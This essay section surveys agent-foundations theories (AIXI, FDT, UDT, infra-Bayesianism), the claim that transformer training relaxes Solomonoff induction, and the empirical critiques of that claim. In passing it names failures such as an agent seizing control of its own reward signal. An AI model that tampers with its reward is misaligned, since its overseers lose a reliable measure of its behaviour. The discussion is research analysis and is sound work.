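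The third standard is continuous relaxation, which replaces a discrete problem with a smooth version that a computer can solve by following gradients. Suppose a design has 100 on-off switches. There are about 10^30 settings, and testing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If each switch becomes a dial that turns smoothly from 0 to 1, and the score varies smoothly with the dials, one gradient calculation shows which way to turn all 100. The method can stop at a setting that is only locally best, or leave a dial between 0 and 1, where it matches neither switch position. Nearly all modern machine learning works this way despite these problems. Wyeth tentatively concludes that discrete optimisation over the real world is intractable, without being sure why, and regards continuous relaxation as serving the other two standards.

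Strength on a later standard can make up for weakness on an earlier one. The choice of prior is arbitrary, but it hardly matters if the agent learns fast enough to correct a bad one, and gradient training is one way to learn quickly from data. This can fail when the prior affects which evidence the agent collects. The coin gives both people the same evidence whatever they believe, but a prior that makes AIXI expect a bad outcome if it departs from a foolish policy also stops it from collecting the evidence that would correct the prior.

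### How the levels score

The table gives Wyeth's scores from February 2025. Prediction has its own row because Wyeth's case for action theory relies heavily on it.

| Theory | Robust definitions | Self-optimisation | Continuous relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone (Solomonoff induction) | Strong | Strong | Yes: training transformers to predict text |
| Action theory (AIXI) | Weaker, since a bad prior can do lasting harm | Proved only for restricted classes of environment | Partial: tree search guided by learned policies and values |
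| Policy theory (FDT) | Uncertain | Doubtful | None known |
| Policy theory (UDT) | Probably fair | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Policy theory (infra-Bayesianism) | Not judged | Apparently, where no mistake is permanent | Not judged |
| Agent theory | Weak | Weak | None known |

AIXI scores lower than prediction alone because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Wyeth suspects that a long record of other agents' interactions could make up for this, since an agent that learns from a record doesn't have to explore dangerous options itself.

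Wyeth thinks FDT's main difficulty is that an agent can't easily work out how its choice is linked to another agent's, and learning may not help. UDT relies on logical induction for its mathematical probabilities, and Wyeth can't see how to make that procedure smooth. An agent designed to do well across every possible mathematical universe may also be hard to tune to ours. Wyeth knows too little about infra-Bayesianism to judge it, but sees no reason it couldn't meet all three standards.

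Agent theory scores worst because the best program depends on the machine that runs it. The strongest agent overall may not work in our universe. A designer can avoid this problem by building in facts about our universe, for example by searching only over valid Python programs or choosing a robot's sensors, but then the theory explains less.

Wyeth concludes that action theory is unambiguously useful and may be a core part of future general AI systems. Early general AI systems probably won't have policy theories in their core logic, though they might discover and adopt one later. Agent theory is an extreme case, too idealised to aim for. Wyeth admits to being more confused about FDT than about AIXI, and to a possible bias from fearing that the situation may not be winnable if these conclusions are wrong.

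The record of reinforcement learning supports the first conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. Wyeth says the Markov decision process is less elegant and less general than AIXI but has probably been far more useful. Action theory's usefulness therefore comes from one model and its generality from another, and no single theory at that level has both.

Some of the lower scores also look too harsh. Infra-Bayesian researchers have since proved new learning guarantees and found an efficient algorithm for a special case. Russell and Subramanian's looser standard for the best program ignores constant differences in machine speed, which makes agent theory somewhat more robust.

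### Text prediction as a relaxation of Solomonoff induction

Wyeth's most ambitious claim is that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, succeed because their training is a continuous relaxation of the problem that Solomonoff induction solves. In both cases the task is to predict the next symbol, see what it was, and go on to the one after. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) draws the same parallel, with a language model's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the place of Solomonoff's symbols. Solomonoff's predictor compares discrete programs. A transformer has billions of adjustable numbers instead, and training changes them a little at a time to reduce

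loss = −log₂ P(next token given the text so far), summed over tokens.

This loss is also a length in bits. If a model gives a text a probability of 2^(−1,000), a standard coding method can store the text in about 1,000 bits, which anyone with the same model can decode. Reducing the loss therefore means finding a shorter description of the data, and Solomonoff's predictor also favours short descriptions.

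One line of research explains how this training could produce Bayesian reasoning that nobody programmed. Suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The predictions with the lowest average loss follow the formula

P(next toss is heads) = (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2).

After three heads in four tosses, the best prediction for the next toss is a 4/6, or 67%, chance of heads. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss must give that answer, the same one a Bayesian would calculate from a uniform prior over the coin's bias. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) states that, in general, a fully trained model of this kind converges to the best Bayesian predictor, and it presents large models as a way around the uncomputable Solomonoff prior. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review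 by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), argues that training on sufficiently varied text has the same effect. The model does the computationally demanding part of the inference during training, then adapts to each new text as it reads.

To get Solomonoff's predictor itself, one would replace the coins with random programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of a universal machine. Transformers predicted this output better than the other networks, but they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar length. Young attributes that weakness to how the networks represented position.

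Young also points out a gap in the comparison. Solomonoff's predictor handles one sequence, whereas a language model learns from a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents end to end doesn't solve this, because their order may add information that isn't in any of them. Young's alternative spreads its initial belief over all universal machines and shifts that belief towards the machines that predict the documents well. Its total excess loss, compared with the process that generated the documents, is less than

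−log₂(initial weight of that process).

If the weight is 2^(−1,000), the total is under 1,000 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per document over a million documents. Young proves that the new predictor belongs to the same class as Solomonoff's, so training on a dataset amounts to choosing a better universal machine. If that describes language models, they learn which universal machine to use, a choice the original theory leaves arbitrary.

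Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, try to connect language models and Solomonoff induction more directly. They build a family of programs that each combine a trained model with a coded text and print that text. Each program contributes to Solomonoff's sum, and a lower loss raises its contribution by shortening the code. But that contribution may be a tiny part of the sum. A predictor that gives each digit of π a one-in-ten chance needs about 3.3 million bits to encode a million digits, while a program that calculates π needs very few. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out more generally that raising a lower bound doesn't show that it is close to the true value. They note that Wan and Mei's later version states this closeness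 as an assumption.

Zenil and colleagues mainly object that the loss contains no preference for short programs. A network with no limits would achieve the lowest loss by matching the distribution of its training data. In the coin example, the even prior came from the choice of coins. A model trained on human text would likewise learn the best predictor of human text, which need not resemble Solomonoff's.

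They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The comparison was a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By the limit on Bayesian learning described earlier, a mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can fall behind it by at most

log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits,

however long the sequence. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models closest to the bound stayed between about 7 and 13 bits behind, as they would if they gave the simple code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. Three others went on losing ground.

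The test shows that these models lack one guarantee that a Solomonoff-style mixture would have, at least on bare strings of digits. It doesn't show how they predict ordinary text, and the models were fairly small. The researchers also discarded any probability a model gave to outputs other than the three digits, and for one model this was up to 83% of the total.

In a second experiment, predictors had to continue a sequence from its first 16 bits. A small transformer trained on those bits alone was right 54% of the time. A search over a list of candidate programs scored 65% when it gave short programs more weight and 75% when it weighted all programs equally. The candidate list included the right answer, so the comparison is little evidence about pretrained models. It also isn't strong evidence for preferring short programs, because equal weights did better.

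Model size is another problem. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models compress data well, but worse than standard programs once the model's own size is counted. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits. Smaller transformers can be competitive, though the paper finds that they generally transfer poorly to kinds of data they weren't trained on. Adding up the model's loss on each text when it first appears in training avoids counting the final parameters and fits Wyeth's description of training better.

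On this evidence, training a transformer is a continuous relaxation of Bayesian prediction over the tasks in its data. It approximates Solomonoff induction only to the extent that those tasks resemble the output of random programs.

### Testing the standards

The third standard favours theories that fit the methods already in use. Solomonoff published his predictor in 1964, and for decades a critic could have said that it had no known relaxation. The mathematics hasn't changed since, but engineers have developed better networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) still says that earlier theories of universal induction don't lead directly to practical training objectives for neural networks, and sets out to provide one for transformers. Knowing how close a theory is to today's methods is useful when time is short, but a low score isn't evidence that the theory is wrong.

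Policy theory may also have a better relaxation than Wyeth allowed. In the small Newcomb game, ordinary training moves the policy away from taking one box because the slope it uses includes the direct loss of 5 but not the gain of 10 through the predictor. A developer who knows that the forecast always matches the policy can include both, which gives a slope of +5 and leads to the best policy. Similarly, in the simplest twin prisoner's dilemma, the slope for cooperating is −1 when one copy's behaviour is held fixed and +1 when both copies change together. Researchers in performative reinforcement learning have begun to look for methods that use the full slope.

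Wyeth's statement that no relaxation is known therefore applies to the general problem in FDT, where the agent hasn't been told which other systems its choice is linked to, but it is too strong for policy theory as a whole. The method still requires knowing how the environment responds, and the response has to be smooth. Nozick's predictor does not respond smoothly, because it leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who might choose at random. If p is the probability of taking only the opaque box, the policy is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) for every p below 1, so the slope points towards taking both boxes, although p = 1 is worth $1,000,000.

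Discrete search guided by language models challenges the standard more directly. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved coding agents by editing their code, with no gradient running through the edits. But a language model proposed those edits, and gradient training produced that model. If one random edit in a million were an improvement, compared with one in 50 of the model's suggestions, the model would reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of 20,000. So the theory being tested doesn't need a relaxation itself, as long as some part of the system has one. This improves the outlook for agent theory in particular.

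Such a search also needs a reliable test. In another experiment by Zenil and colleagues, a program repeatedly guessed the rule behind a sequence of bits. After 14 rounds, its predictions were still only 54% accurate when it added its own guesses to its evidence, compared with 99% when it received one true bit per round and 100% when it chose which bit to receive. If nobody can check whether an agent has improved, neither gradients nor discrete search will help much.

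### Standards the list leaves out

None of the three standards requires a theory to match any existing agent. The forum essay *Agent foundations* places research on such theories outside both science, where a theory has to match observations, and mathematics, where the axioms needn't describe anything real. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) proposes a standard closer to science. It treats calling something an agent as choosing a way to model it, and holds that the best model predicts well without being too complicated.

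Hallgren's first example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route to food through a maze. A control theorist models it as a network of feedback loops and predicts that it won't learn from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats its regions as cooperating parts with goals of their own, and better predicts how it responds to new kinds of disturbance. Hallgren concludes that each description is right in some settings.

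More detail is worthwhile when there is more behaviour to predict. Suppose a simple model takes 20 bits to state and leaves 300 bits of error, while a detailed model takes 150 bits and leaves 100. The detailed model has the lower total, 250 against 320. With a tenth as much behaviour to explain, the errors shrink to 30 and 10 bits, and the simple model has the lower total, 50 against 160. By this standard, the three levels are alternative models of the same system. An action theory may be enough for a program that plays chess alone, while a policy theory may justify its extra complexity once thousands of copies meet each other. Wyeth grants that current theories describe language models poorly, and calls a language model a "massive black box" that handles decisions by almost completely unknown means.

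Another possible standard is whether a theory helps an imperfect agent become more rational. Telling someone to act like AIXI doesn't help if they can't calculate what AIXI would do, just as "play the perfect move" doesn't help a chess player. Logical induction does better, since it describes how a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics improve with more time to think. Wyeth credits it with guarantees about self-consistency and self-trust, but doubts its importance for real systems because it has no known relaxation. Agent theory also does better here than in the table. It accounts for the resources that thinking uses, so a quick rule of thumb can be a better choice than an exact method that takes too long.

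The third standard is whether a theory helps us anticipate failures that a simpler one can't express. Suppose a company tests a trading program. Each sale earns $10, minus 2 cents for every copy of the program that is selling. The single copy in the trial earns $9.98 per sale. When the company runs 1,000 copies, they all sell at once and each loses $10. The trial's records contained no errors, so an action theorist working only from them would have had no reason for concern. A policy theorist would have asked before the launch what happens when every copy follows the same rule.

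Wyeth thinks action theory can be used to show its own limits. In the introduction to the essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes restating the informal objections to AIXI as theorems in AIXI's own framework, and expects that researchers can repair many of the failures there, or that many won't occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter carried out part of this plan. In the cleaning robot example, their framework can explain why AIXI never learns that radiation alters its actions. But someone first had to suspect that actions could be altered, and then describe a world where they are, which none of AIXI's hypotheses does.

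So an action theory that works for today's systems probably can't predict by itself where it will fail in stronger ones. It can predict failures that come from an agent pursuing its goal too well, such as seizing control of the reward, but not those that come from others reading the agent's policy or from thinking overheating the processor, because it has no terms for either. The lower levels are useful for finding these failures even if nobody ever builds an agent from them.

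### From theory to working program in five years

Wyeth ends the essay on usefulness by proposing that the mathematics of decision theory should typically lead to papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, five years later, even if other people write them. Otherwise nobody will have tested a safety method based on decision theory by the time developers need it. Wyeth also hopes theory could help engineers divide a language model into parts with known functions, such as a predictor and a planner.

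Few theories have met this timetable. Infra-Bayesianism dates from 2020, and its first working program for Newcomb-like problems came in 2026. Orseau and Ring's account of embedded agents appeared in 2012, and the first algorithm in that tradition came 13 years later. The experiment with transformers and a universal machine came 60 years after Solomonoff's 1964 predictor, which a five-year rule would have counted as a failure in 1969.

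A reader of *Modeling versus Implementation* objects instead that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers developed FDT, was trying to clear up basic confusions about agents, and that building one was at most an eventual goal. The reader adds that the institute gave up this work largely because it was so slow that language models overtook it. Although this defends the researchers' aims, the slow progress supports Wyeth's worry about time.

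The deadline makes sense for theories that people intend to implement. Applied to every theory, it would favour whatever is easiest to train and discourage work whose main result is a warning. A theory used as a model should instead make a falsifiable prediction about existing systems. The 2021 theorem by Bell and colleagues, that certain simple learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, nearly meets this standard. The 2026 experiment with copies of the language model Kimi doesn't directly confirm the theorem, which covers a different kind of learner, but it did find the kind of failure the theorem had described five years earlier.
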